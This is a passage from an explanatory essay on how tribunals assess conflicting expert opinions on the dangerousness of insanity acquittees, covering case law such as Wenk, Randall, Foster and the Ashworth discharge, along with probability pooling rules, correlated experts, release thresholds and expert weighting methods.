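Chapman's error is a very good reason to set aside his conclusion, because anyone can check his report against the records and the error concerns the main source of danger. Smail's reliance on Wenk's word is a reason to discount his opinion, and perhaps to set it aside if nothing else supported it. Palermo's omission seems a weaker reason to discount his opinion. It left the judge unable to assess the release plan, but the judge could have asked Palermo what conditions he had in mind.

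Wenk had also gone ten years without abusing drugs, though in confinement. The judge thought no safeguards would stop him from relapsing outside. A fuller decision might have considered whether regular testing or supervised housing could detect a relapse before he hurt anyone.

The appeal court identified these faults by reading the reports itself. According to Curley, the trial judge relied mainly on the relapse and pointed out that psychiatric experts had made wrong predictions before. The appeal court also acknowledged that it might have decided differently on its own view of the evidence. Its ruling is therefore good authority for the judge's power to reject the experts but weaker support for how he used that power.

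### Turning the experts' evidence against their conclusion

In *State of Wisconsin v. Alan Adin Randall* (Brennan, 2011), the experts made no obvious factual error. Randall was 16 when he shot dead two police officers who surprised him during a burglary of their station. The parties at his trial agreed that he was not guilty of the murders by reason of insanity, based on a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. More than 30 years later, he applied again for conditional release. The experts for the state, the court and the defence all testified that he was not mentally ill and posed a low risk.

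But two of them also thought the original diagnosis had been wrong. Randall had never taken medication for schizophrenia, and they did not believe it could have gone into remission without treatment. The state's expert testified that he had not been mentally ill at all at the time of the murders.

The judge saw that this finding undermined part of the case for release. The absence of illness would be reassuring if illness had caused the killings. If it had not, nobody had explained why he killed the officers, and his current good health was little help in predicting whether he might do something similar again.

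This is a legitimate use of an expert's findings against the expert's conclusion, but it has limits. The experts had also used actuarial instruments, which estimate risk from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. Brennan mentioned this testing, but she answered the experts' low estimates only by saying that the judge did not have to accept them. Doubt about the old diagnosis does not obviously weaken an estimate that doesn't depend on that diagnosis. The lack of an explanation for the crime also makes a forecast more uncertain, but it doesn't prove that the offender is still dangerous.

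The judge therefore needed other evidence, and he relied on the brutality of the murders and on Randall's conduct in hospital. Randall had secretly bought a property for $42,000 with an inheritance, hidden forbidden items there and kept keys that he claimed to have handed over. At a second hospital he had brought buckshot and a rope into his living unit. The judge thought this secrecy resembled Randall's behaviour before the killings. Randall replied that none of it was violent, and that the first hospital had punished him only by withdrawing his work pass for ten days. His reply is somewhat persuasive, since the staff who knew him best evidently did not treat the violations as an emergency.

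The judge also claimed that nothing had changed except the passage of time. That seems hasty, because aging from 16 to about 50 is itself relevant to the risk of violence.

The same finding might have freed Randall in another state, because *Foucha v. Louisiana* restricts the power to hold an acquittee who is no longer mentally ill. But Wisconsin's highest court had ruled in 1995 that the state could constitutionally keep someone in Randall's position confined under its law because he was dangerous.

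### What must remain after the opinion is gone

Setting aside an opinion in favour of release does not prove that the patient is dangerous. This mattered less in *Ecker*, because the judge could refuse release if he was unable to conclude that Ecker would be safe. In the two Wisconsin cases, the state had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, so the judges needed enough other evidence to meet that standard.

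Suppose the records alone would make a tribunal 60% sure that a patient's risk is above the release threshold. Three experts then testify that he is safe, and the tribunal's confidence falls to 30%. If it discovers that all three relied on the same false fact, it may set their opinions aside and return to 60%, but it has no reason to go to 90%. The state has still not proved its case if clear and convincing evidence means about 75%.

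An exception applies if the patient supplied the false fact, because the lie may itself be evidence about his insight or honesty, which the tribunal can count. Curley could not tell whether Wenk had minimised his drug use to Chapman or Chapman had failed to check the records. Only minimising it would count against Wenk.

*Wenk* meets this test more clearly than *Randall*. Wenk had relapsed during his previous release, and the experts accepted that toluene was connected to his offences, so the judge had positive evidence of danger even if he discounted their opinions. Randall's rule-breaking was less closely connected to violence. The appeal court nevertheless asked only whether any credible evidence supported the judge's finding, which is a much easier question than whether he was right.

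Courts in other states also impose limits. In *People v. McDonough* (2011), California's Court of Appeal considered when a judge's rejection of unanimous experts becomes arbitrary. Rejecting their opinion for a reason that would apply to every patient, such as that psychiatrists have often been wrong, is close to arbitrary if nothing connects that reason to the case. Such reasoning would allow a judge to reject any favourable opinion and keep anyone in hospital indefinitely.

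### How the power goes wrong

In Franklin Foster's case in Connecticut, the professionals disagreed about whether he still needed supervision 18 years after he attacked two schoolchildren. Two psychiatrists had expressed concern about how he would manage without it. His psychotherapist, Daniel Papapietro, and his release supervisor, Madeline Rodriguez, did not believe he would be a risk without conditions. The trial judge sided with the psychiatrists and the state's review board. In the opinion published by LAW.co, the majority upheld that decision, partly because treating clinicians and courts have different priorities, as the court in *DeVeau* had also reasoned.

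The courts also used findings from the two witnesses whose conclusions they rejected. Rodriguez had reported that Foster still made inappropriate comments to women and worried that he might be sabotaging his own release. Papapietro had testified that Foster sometimes missed or refused his medication. A court may properly rely on such findings, but it can easily pick only the ones that suit it. Foster had not become violent when he missed those doses, and Papapietro described his touching of others as childlike and not sexual. According to the LAW.co text, the majority acknowledged the lack of violence. A decision that mentioned only the missed doses would have misrepresented Papapietro's evidence.

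The majority thought the case might be close to the "outer limits" of when the state can justify keeping someone committed. In *State v. Foster (Concurrence)*, Justice Ecker agreed that the evidence was just sufficient, but he seriously objected to how the trial judge had used it.

The trial judge said his main concern was protecting schoolchildren. According to Ecker, the only evidence the judge identified for that danger was the original attack in 2001, when Foster's illness was just emerging and untreated. Nothing suggested that Foster had considered harming another child in the following 18 years, despite spending long periods in the community. The judge had also talked about school shootings, including the massacre at Sandy Hook, but Ecker dismissed these as "groundless fears drawn from the evening news" that had nothing to do with Foster.

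An old crime is relevant because it shows what the person can do when ill or angry. But the crime never changes, so if its gravity alone were enough to prove that the person is still dangerous, no amount of treatment or good behaviour could justify release. The decision-maker needs to connect the crime to something current, such as a symptom that has persisted or a situation that is likely to recur. In *Wenk*, that connection was the drug addiction.

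A judge can also go wrong by filling gaps in the evidence with his own clinical theory. Ecker worried about reasoning that a patient might experience stress, which might lead her to stop taking medication, which might cause a relapse, which might make her want to hurt someone, and she might then do it. Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is much less so. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of reaching violence by this route is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

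How likely a patient is to relapse without medication is a clinical question, so a lay judge who answers it himself is adding to the evidence rather than evaluating it. A psychiatrist on a tribunal is better placed to answer, but should still put the point to the witnesses. *Continued Commitment, Equal Protection, and Dangerousness of Insanity Acquittees* (2026), a commentary on the case in a psychiatry and law journal, advises evaluators to explain how the person's illness, danger and risk of relapse without compulsory treatment are connected. An evaluator who does so leaves the court less room to invent the connection.

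### When each condition has a majority but release does not

When there are several evaluators, counting their findings can produce a different result from counting their conclusions, even if each report is internally consistent. Suppose the law allows another patient to leave hospital only if his illness is controlled and the supervision plan is adequate. Three evaluators assess both conditions.

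| Evaluator | Is the illness controlled? | Is the plan adequate? | Should he be released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three experts oppose release, yet a majority thinks each condition is met. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges, and it became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. A tribunal could order or refuse release and, either way, claim to follow the majority of experts.

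If the tribunal counts the experts' opinions on each condition separately, it will release a patient whom only A considers ready. It may also mistake two modest majorities for strong evidence that both conditions are met. If the tribunal is 70% sure that the illness is controlled and 70% sure that the plan is adequate, and the two questions are unrelated, it should be only 49% sure that both are true.

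Counting the final recommendations is no safer. B and C both oppose release, but they disagree on both conditions, so neither supports the other's reason. B's objection might also be easy to meet. If the hospital finds a better hostel and B accepts the plan, two of the three evaluators will favour release, even though no one has changed their mind about the illness.

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose each evaluator answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

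| True situation | Chance of release if the tribunal counts each condition | Chance of release if it counts recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions are met | 80% | 70% |
| Only one condition is met | 9% | 7% |
| Neither condition is met | 1% | Less than 1% |

Counting recommendations leads to slightly fewer wrongful releases but noticeably more wrongful detentions. A tribunal that chooses its counting method case by case therefore changes how cautious its decision is, often without realising it, even though the legal test and the burden of proof are supposed to set the level of caution.

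A different voting rule won't remove the difficulty. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions can meet four reasonable requirements at once. The rule would have to accept any consistent set of opinions from each person, treat everyone equally, settle every question in the same way from the answers to that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent result. A tribunal has to give up one of these, and it has good reason to give up treating everyone equally, because the evaluators know different things.

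Suppose B is a psychiatrist and C is a social worker who runs community supervision. The psychiatrist thinks the illness is controlled and the social worker thinks the plan is adequate, so the evidence for release is quite strong. If B is instead the social worker and C the psychiatrist, the same table shows that the psychiatrist thinks the illness is not controlled and the social worker thinks the plan is inadequate, so the case for release is weak.

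The tribunal should therefore use the best evidence on each condition to reach its own view, and then decide whether it is sufficiently sure that both are met. If its answer differs from most of the recommendations, it should find out whether B or C had a reason that the two questions did not cover. For example, B might think that the plan is adequate for a stable patient but not for this one, which would mean that the two conditions are not independent.

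Panel members can split in the same way. If two members would refuse release for incompatible reasons, the panel should discuss each condition before it votes on the outcome.

### When setting aside is justified

A decision-maker can most easily defend rejecting an expert's conclusion after identifying the faulty step in the reasoning, giving the expert a chance to correct it, and considering the findings that support the conclusion as well as those that do not. The remaining evidence must then meet the legal test on its own.

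Most of the cases above involve judges who rejected optimistic opinions, but judges can also reject pessimistic ones. A footnote in the *Foster* opinion published by LAW.co describes *State v. Dickinson*, a 2006 decision by a Connecticut trial court. The state's review board had relied on an acquittee's inappropriate flirting with female staff to conclude that he was dangerous. The court did not think the flirting supported this conclusion. It accepted four psychiatrists' evidence that he was not dangerous and held that the state had failed to prove its case.

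In the running example, the tribunal should ask C to explain the step from 12% to 40%. C might reply that the instrument ignores recent incidents on the ward, and that for patients with this history a fight after a long quiet period has often preceded serious violence. If C can produce research or well-documented cases that support this, the tribunal has to weigh them and can no longer dismiss the estimate as unsupported, though it may still think 40% is too high.

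If C can only repeat that the incident is worrying, the tribunal may set aside C's 40% estimate. It must still keep C's findings, including the incident and the instrument's figure of 12%. That figure is higher than A's and B's estimates, and it does not account for the recent incident. If the incident raises the patient's risk by more than a quarter, from 12% to over 15%, he is above the release threshold even without C's estimate.

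## Combining the assessments and comparing them with the threshold

Suppose C answers the tribunal's questions with good research on patients like this one, so the tribunal can no longer set aside C's 40% estimate. A and B have heard C's answers and still put the risk at 5% and 10%. The tribunal now has three estimates it must take seriously and a release threshold of 15%.

*Pooling* means combining several experts' probabilities into one by a stated rule. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the rules that statisticians had proposed by then. The linear pool and the logarithmic pool are by far the most studied, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). These two rules lead to opposite decisions in the running example.

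### The linear and logarithmic pools

The *linear pool* is a weighted average. If the evaluators' probabilities are a, b and c, and their weights u, v and w add up to 1, then:

combined probability = (u × a) + (v × b) + (w × c)

With equal weights, the result is (5% + 10% + 40%) ÷ 3, or 18.3%. The tribunal refuses release.

The *logarithmic pool* works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

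combined odds = (odds of a)^u × (odds of b)^v × (odds of c)^w

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds. The three estimates correspond to odds of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.667. Their product is about 0.0039, and its cube root is 0.157. Converted back to a probability, that is 0.157 ÷ 1.157, or 13.6%, so the tribunal releases the patient.

The two results differ because the logarithmic pool responds much more to differences between small probabilities. If A's estimate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the linear pool would only fall from 18.3% to 16.8%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 13.6% to 6.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a way of taking experts seriously when they give something a low probability. That is an advantage if the experts can tell 5% from 0.5%, but evaluators of dangerousness probably can't, since a record of 20 released patients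 is too short even to distinguish 10% from 20%.

The logarithmic pool also lets one overconfident expert decide the case. James Grigson, the psychiatrist in *Barefoot*, claimed to be 100% certain. If two colleagues had put the risk at 10%, the linear pool would have given 40% and the logarithmic pool 100%.

On the other hand, the logarithmic pool has the advantage that evaluators who agree on the effect of new evidence can update before or after pooling and get the same result. Suppose all the evaluators agree that a late report halves the odds of violence. A tribunal using the linear pool gets 10.9% if the evaluators update before it averages their estimates, and 10.1% if it averages first and then updates. The logarithmic pool gives 7.3% either way.

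### Which rule fits the disagreement

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each weight is the probability of its alternative. Their example is a question about "Cambridge" that might mean the English city or the American one.

This is quite close to the tribunal's position. Either the incident shows that the patient's old pattern is returning, and his risk is about 40%, or it was a scuffle over a television, and his risk is about 7.5%, the average of A's and B's estimates. If the tribunal thinks there is a one-in-three chance that C has read the incident correctly, the patient's overall risk is 18.3%.

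The logarithmic pool is exactly right in less familiar situations, such as when two experts have separate evidence and each reports odds of 16 to 1 when their own evidence supports only 4 to 1. Nothing suggests that A, B and C have exaggerated their evidence in this way.

If the experts have separate evidence and do not exaggerate it, the tribunal should start from the usual rate of violence among such patients and adjust the odds for each expert in turn, rather than average the assessments. Suppose that rate is 10%. A's 5% roughly halves the odds, B's 10% leaves them unchanged and C's 40% multiplies them by six. The result is 24%, well above the plain average. But A and B relied on the same earlier report, so this calculation would count that report twice.

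For this tribunal, the linear pool seems the better choice, because the evaluators mainly disagree about which of two readings of the incident is right. The choice would matter less if the threshold were 50%. Tammet and colleagues proved that, with two experts, averaging their probabilities, using the logarithmic pool and multiplying their odds always give results on the same side of 50%. Release thresholds are usually far lower, and the rules can then give results on opposite sides of the threshold.

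In *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Winkler (1999) treat the formula for combining expert opinions as only one part of designing the process. The tribunal should therefore pool the estimates only after checking that the evaluators had the same records and answered the same question.

The tribunal also needs to know what it is legally required to compare with the threshold. Its estimate is 18.3%, but it is two-thirds sure that the risk is only 7.5%. If the legal test uses the tribunal's best single estimate of the risk, it must refuse release. If the state has to prove that the risk is probably above 15%, the state has failed, because the tribunal is only one-third sure of that.

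### What a discount does to the result

The table shows how the decision depends on what the tribunal does with the same three reports.

| How the tribunal combines the reports | Combined risk | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 18.3% | Refuse |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 13.6% | Release |
| Majority vote | None | Release |
| Set aside C's estimate and average A and B | 7.5% | Release |
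| Replace C's estimate with the instrument's 12% and average all three | 9% | Release |
| Count A and B as one source, linear pool | 23.75% | Refuse |
| Count A and B as one source, logarithmic pool | 18.4% | Refuse |

A majority vote doesn't take into account how far each estimate is from the threshold. Whether C had estimated the risk at 16% or 90%, the patient would still have gone free by two votes to one.

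Replacing C's estimate with 12% is nearly as drastic as setting C aside, even though it looks like a compromise. The instrument does not account for the recent incident, and A and B consider it trivial, so the 9% figure barely reflects the possibility that the incident was serious.

Less drastic discounts can also decide the case. Suppose the tribunal uses the linear pool and gives A and B equal weight. The combined risk reaches 15% when C has about 23% of the total weight:

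(0.77 × 7.5%) + (0.23 × 40%) = 15%

C starts with a third of the weight, and the decision changes when C counts for 60% as much as A or B. If a tribunal wrote that it gave C "somewhat less weight", it might mean 80% as much, which would lead it to refuse release, or 50% as much, which would lead it to order release. Under the logarithmic pool, C needs about 39% of the weight, more than an equal share, to keep the patient in hospital.

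The tribunal may not know whether its discount should be 20% or 50%, but it can ask whether its reason for discounting C's assessment is strong enough to justify giving it less than 60% of the weight of A's. A short interview might not justify that, while a serious scoring error that C will not correct might well do so.

### Evaluators who share their errors

If the tribunal counts A and B as one source, both pooling formulas lead to refusal, so it may learn more by finding out how much A and B overlap than by choosing between the formulas.

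The extreme assumption that B adds nothing to A is often too harsh. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how to treat a group of overlapping experts as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by a random error, and σ² is the variance of that error, a measure of how widely it spreads. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, so r is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The error in the average of n estimates then has a variance of:

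σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If each of n experts' estimates has error variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r, the variance of the average estimate is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For independent experts, it would be σ² ÷ n. The average of n correlated experts therefore has the same variance as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, three experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, independent experts.

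Adding more experts of the same kind soon adds little, because the group is never more informative than 1 ÷ r independent experts, where r is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are slightly less informative than two independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to voting and gives the example of a thousand-member committee whose votes, with a correlation of only 0.1, are about as informative as ten independent votes.

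The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that they do not all lean in the same direction. Averaging more opinions does not reduce a shared lean. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to normally distributed (bell-shaped) errors. That can be a reasonable approximation for many quantities, but it is rough for probabilities as low as 5%, where an estimate cannot be more than five points too low.

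In the formula, r is the correlation between experts' mistakes, so a tribunal also cannot simply use a published correlation between their judgments. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts' judgments in medicine. With those figures, three doctors would count as about 1.2 independent ones. But doctors' judgments agree partly because the doctors are often right, so the correlation between their mistakes may be much lower.

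Broomell and Budescu also built a model of why experts agree. The most important factor was how closely the facts the experts rely on are related. One evaluator might concentrate on a patient's convictions and another on his behaviour on the ward. If patients with more convictions also tend to behave worse on the ward, the two evaluators will usually agree. So the tribunal cannot assume that evaluators who emphasise different facts are independent.

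In the running example, the correlations are unequal, because A and B share a source and C may not. Suppose A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.5 and C's errors are unrelated to theirs. Together, A and B then count as 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 independent evaluators, and C counts as one. C should therefore get 1 ÷ 2.33 = 43% of the weight, which gives a combined risk of 21.4%.

Allowing for any positive correlation between A and B increases C's share, so a tribunal that wants to reduce that share below 23% must find a fault in C's own work.

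### Where a threshold of 15% comes from

The law rarely gives a number, but a tribunal can work out what any number implies. Let D be the cost of a needless detention, meaning the detention of someone who would not have committed serious violence. Let R be the cost of a wrongful release, meaning the release of someone who does. If the patient's risk is p, the expected costs are:

- detention: (1 − p) × D
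- release: p × R

Detention is better when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D. Rearranging, the threshold is:

p* = D ÷ (D + R)

Tammet and colleagues use the same rule to decide when a person should check a computer's answer for faults. If the loss from a needless check is 0.2, and missing a fault loses 0.8 more than checking would have, it is worth checking whenever the chance of a fault is above 20%.

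A release threshold of 15% means that R is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, times D. If 100 patients each have a risk of exactly 15%, holding them all prevents 15 from committing serious violence and needlessly detains the other 85, or about 5.7 needless detentions for each violent patient held. Anyone who sets the threshold at 15% accepts that ratio. At a threshold of 5%, it rises to 19 needless detentions for each violent patient held.

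By the same calculation, detention is justified with the linear pool's 18.3% if a wrongful release is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless detention, and with the logarithmic pool's 13.6% if it is more than about 6.4 times as bad. The choice of pool affects the decision only if the ratio is between those two figures. Someone who thinks it is 3 or 20 can therefore ignore the difference.

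Psychiatrists have no more authority to set this ratio than to set the threshold. But an evaluator who recommends release without estimating the risk has applied some ratio of his own, perhaps without noticing. This is a good reason to ask him for the estimate.

Parliament has the best claim to set the ratio, because it can hear from both possible victims and people who might be detained, and voters can remove its members. But a word such as "minimal" leaves much of the choice to panels. If one panel treats it as 5% and another as 10%, two similar prisoners can get opposite results even though the panels agree about their risk. Publishing a number would make decisions more consistent. Politicians would also have to defend that number the first time someone whose assessed risk was below it committed murder, which may be one reason they prefer words.

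A fixed number would also be flawed in principle, because the harm of a needless detention depends on how long it lasts. If D doubled because the patient faced four more years in hospital instead of two, while R stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 26%. The patient could then leave even on the 23.75% estimate. The older English parole test left more room for this reasoning than the minimal-risk test does.

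The formula also leaves out conditional release. If a staffed hostel would cut the patient's risk from 18% to 10%, the tribunal should compare 10% with the threshold.

### Weighting evaluators by test questions

All these calculations need weights, and a tribunal may have no track record to base them on. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, the Classical Model, that creates a short track record.

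The organiser asks each expert test questions from their field, often called *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. Experts answer with ranges. For example, an evaluator might estimate how many of the last 60 patients discharged from a hospital returned within two years, giving a best estimate and a range she is 90% sure contains the answer.

Each expert gets two scores. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the ranges match the answers. If an evaluator answers 20 questions with 90% ranges, about two answers should fall outside them. If eight do, she is overconfident. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert who says "between 0 and 60" every time will never be wrong but gives no useful information. Cooke's method multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.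 A linear pool then combines the experts' answers to the real question using these weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key decision-support procedure during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Others have applied it to public health and aviation safety.

In early results, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers judged the results by the same formula that set the weights, and on the same test questions. The results therefore do not independently show that Cooke's weights are better.

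In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a fairer test on 33 newer studies. They hid some of the test questions, set the weights from the rest and checked the combined forecasts against the hidden answers. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, Cooke's method outscored equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. It scored higher because its ranges were narrower, though it was less statistically accurate than equal weights on the hidden questions.

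Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later tested whether the differences in experts' performance were due to luck by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. The real experts' performance varied more than that of the shuffled ones, which suggests that some experts really are better than others.

Identifying them from a short test is harder. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Bolger and Rowe thought ten seed questions were too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Seed questions may also overlap, so that one misunderstanding leads to several wrong answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

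*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian alternative to Cooke's method on the database of 45 studies, and the alternative scored better more often than not. It had a clearer advantage over equal weights than over Cooke's method, so the comparison still mildly supports weighting experts by performance.

The evidence for Cooke's method is fairly good when a panel of engineers or volcanologists can answer relevant test questions, but much weaker for release hearings. An evaluator might know how often discharged patients return and still misjudge the patient she is assessing. With only three evaluators, one unlucky test result could also remove a third of the assessments.

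A hospital or parole authority could still test its regular evaluators over several years, outside any particular case. Colson and Cooke reported in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. Evaluators of dangerousness may do no better, and they would benefit from learning how accurate they are.

### When another evaluation is worth having

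Tribunals often consider seeking a fourth opinion when their experts disagree. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, recommend estimating what new information is worth before collecting it or consulting more experts. A report has no value for a decision if no finding in it would change what the tribunal does.

Suppose the tribunal thinks there is a one-in-three chance that C is right, and its threshold is 15%. Without more evidence, it puts the risk at 18.3% and refuses release. A fourth evaluator could study the incident and side either with C or with A and B.

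| How often the fourth evaluator picks the right side | Risk if she sides with A and B | Risk if she sides with C | Does her report matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.6% | 21.4% | No, the tribunal refuses either way |
| 80% | 11.1% | 29.2% | Yes, the tribunal releases if she sides with A and B |

An evaluator's report can change the decision only if she is right more than 62.5% of the time. An evaluator who is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, but her report can't change the decision.

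The tribunal can measure the value of a good report in needless detentions, counting each wrongful release as 5.7 of them. If the tribunal refuses release now, the expected loss is 0.82 of a needless detention, because there is an 82% chance that the patient would have harmed nobody. With the 80% evaluator's help, the expected loss falls to 0.66. If the tribunal could learn for certain who was right, it would fall to 0.48. So the report is worth having if the combined burden of its fee and the delay is less than about a sixth of a needless detention.

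The delay does the patient little harm in this case, because he would stay in hospital anyway. If the tribunal were about to release him, the delay would keep him locked up for weeks longer.

These figures depend on the tribunal's starting view. If it were already 95% sure that A and B were right, it would release the patient whatever the 80% evaluator concluded, so her report would seem pointless. An overconfident tribunal will therefore ask for too little evidence.

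Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Hogarth showing that adding an expert helps more if she lowers the average correlation within the group, so choosing the most accurate individual may do less good. The tribunal might therefore look for an additional evaluator whose training differs from that of A and B. She should see all the original records, but not the other evaluators' conclusions until she has written down her own estimate.

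Other evidence is sometimes more useful than another expert opinion. A nurse who saw the fight may be able to resolve more questions about it than a psychiatrist who reads about it. A few escorted visits outside the hospital could also show how the patient behaves under less supervision. If the legal deadline has arrived, or every further expert would have to rely on the same limited records, the tribunal should decide the case and resolve any remaining doubt against the party with the burden of proof.

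### The objection to deciding by formula

Courts do not decide cases this way, and there are good arguments that they shouldn't. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors in a rape trial to use Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating probabilities, to combine the evidence. It thought jurors should use their common sense and discuss the evidence together.

Averaging raises further problems at a release hearing. The evaluators' figures may be guesses, and averaging them to one decimal place doesn't make them measurements. Evaluators who know that the tribunal will average their estimates can also exaggerate. Under the linear pool, C could raise the result by ten points by changing 40% to 70%. The person whose liberty is at stake is also entitled to have his arguments answered, which averaging does not do.

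These objections are convincing against a rule that the pooled figure must decide the case, but less so against calculating one at all. A tribunal that reaches a decision after reading three conflicting reports has given each some weight, even if nobody can see how much. By trying several weights, it can find out whether its decision depends on them. If C's estimate were 12%, every method in the table would lead to release, so the choice of method wouldn't matter. With C's estimate at 40%, the decision changes when C's weight falls below 60% of A's, so it depends mostly on the tribunal's reason for discounting C.

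The arithmetic can also reveal an unintended discount. The tribunal's members might believe they have taken C seriously because they discussed the report at length. But if they then release the patient because two of the three evaluators supported release, they give no weight to the size of C's estimate.

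## Giving reasons that survive review

Once a tribunal has decided how much weight each evaluator deserves, it has to write down why. The losing side may then ask a court to review the decision. An English judge reviewing it compares the tribunal's reasons with the evidence the tribunal had, and does not usually hear the experts again or choose between them. The judge can quash the decision if the reasons are missing or do not support the result. A tribunal then normally has to hear the case again.

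### The discharge from Ashworth

The leading English case on conflicting experts is the Court of Appeal's *H, R (on the application of) v Ashworth Hospital Authority & Ors* (2002). H had paranoid schizophrenia and a history of violence going back to the early 1980s. A tribunal released him from Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, in 1991, but he relapsed. In 1994 he chased his former partner with a knife, and soon afterwards he hit a junior doctor about 20 times. He then went to Ashworth, another high-security hospital. Doctors substantially increased his medication in 1998, and he was not physically violent after that.

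When a tribunal considered his case in March 2001, it had nine reports from six doctors.

| Doctor | Connection with H | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Treated him at Ashworth until 1997 | Discharge under supervision |
| Croy | In charge of his treatment since 1998 | Stay in hospital, with a move to medium security if a unit could manage him |
| Heads | Worked for the mental health trust in his home area | Stay in maximum security |
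| Cole | Reported to the tribunal | Long-term medium security |
| Lomax | Instructed by H's solicitors | Move to medium security |
| Duncan | Instructed by H's solicitors | No discharge |

Even Williams had not recommended outright discharge in his report. He wanted H to leave under a form of supervision that required an application from Croy. At the hearing he realised that she would not make one, and only then said clearly that H should go free. A social worker had also warned that the local council could not offer H suitable accommodation.

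The hearing lasted three hours. At about 1.55 pm the tribunal announced that it was discharging H with effect from 2 pm. He had nowhere to go, so he agreed to stay at Ashworth as a voluntary patient.

In its written reasons, the tribunal noted that H accepted he was ill, took his medication and had presented well. It then accepted Williams's evidence about H's assurance that he would comply with treatment, his three years without violence, his insight into his illness, and a recent period of stability in which he had kept a job. It did not mention any of the other doctors.

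The hospital challenged the decision. A High Court judge quashed it, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In passages published by the Legal Action Group, Lord Justice Dyson pointed out that the other doctors knew about all four points and had still advised against discharge, so those points could not explain why Williams was right and the others wrong. The tribunal needed to address the other doctors' concerns, especially as earlier releases had failed, H had not lived in the community for years, and even the two experts on his own side opposed discharge.

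In Dyson's view, a tribunal may prefer one doctor to five, but it has to show how it reached that view, and it needs particularly strong reasons when it rejects most of the expert evidence. He thought the same duty applied whether the rejected experts supported or opposed discharge.

The tribunal also discharged H before anyone had arranged his care outside the hospital, which the High Court judge called a "step in the dark". It gave no written reason for not waiting. According to notes by H's solicitor, the tribunal said at the time that, in its experience, nothing ever happened at Ashworth, however often tribunals deferred a discharge. That may have been a fair complaint about the hospital, but it didn't show that H would be safe with nowhere to live.

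H's barrister defended the short reasons by arguing that tribunal members worked part-time with little administrative help and that the parties already knew the case. Dyson replied that a shortage of resources could not make inadequate reasons adequate. He wrote that "both the detained persons and members of the public are entitled to adequate reasons", since the patient's liberty and other people's safety are both at stake. He added that the tribunal could not assume every reader knew the case. A social worker deciding later whether to seek the patient's readmission might never have seen the reports, and the patient might not remember the hearing accurately. But Dyson accepted that good reasons could be brief.

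The hospital also made a mistake when it detained H again a week after the discharge. The Legal Action Group's *R (H) v Ashworth Hospital Authority* explains that this was unlawful because the hospital relied on the same reasons that the tribunal had rejected. It should have asked a court to review the discharge and suspend it in the meantime. By the time of the appeal, the result no longer affected H because another tribunal had refused to discharge him.

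### How much explanation a dispute needs

Dyson took a distinction from *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, an earlier Court of Appeal decision. If two witnesses remember an event differently, a judge may have little to add after saying which one he believes. But if each side has offered reasons and analysis, as experts who disagree about dangerousness nearly always have, the judge has to engage with them and explain why one case is better.

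A later mental health case, summarised by Mental Health Law Online, was decided on this point. The patient wanted to be free of the hospital's power to recall him. He had credible expert evidence that if his risk rose, doctors could use their ordinary powers to detain him instead. The tribunal quoted another doctor, who had said that recall would be available but had not addressed this alternative. It called that doctor's evidence "more apt" without explaining why, and the appeal tribunal found its reasons inadequate.

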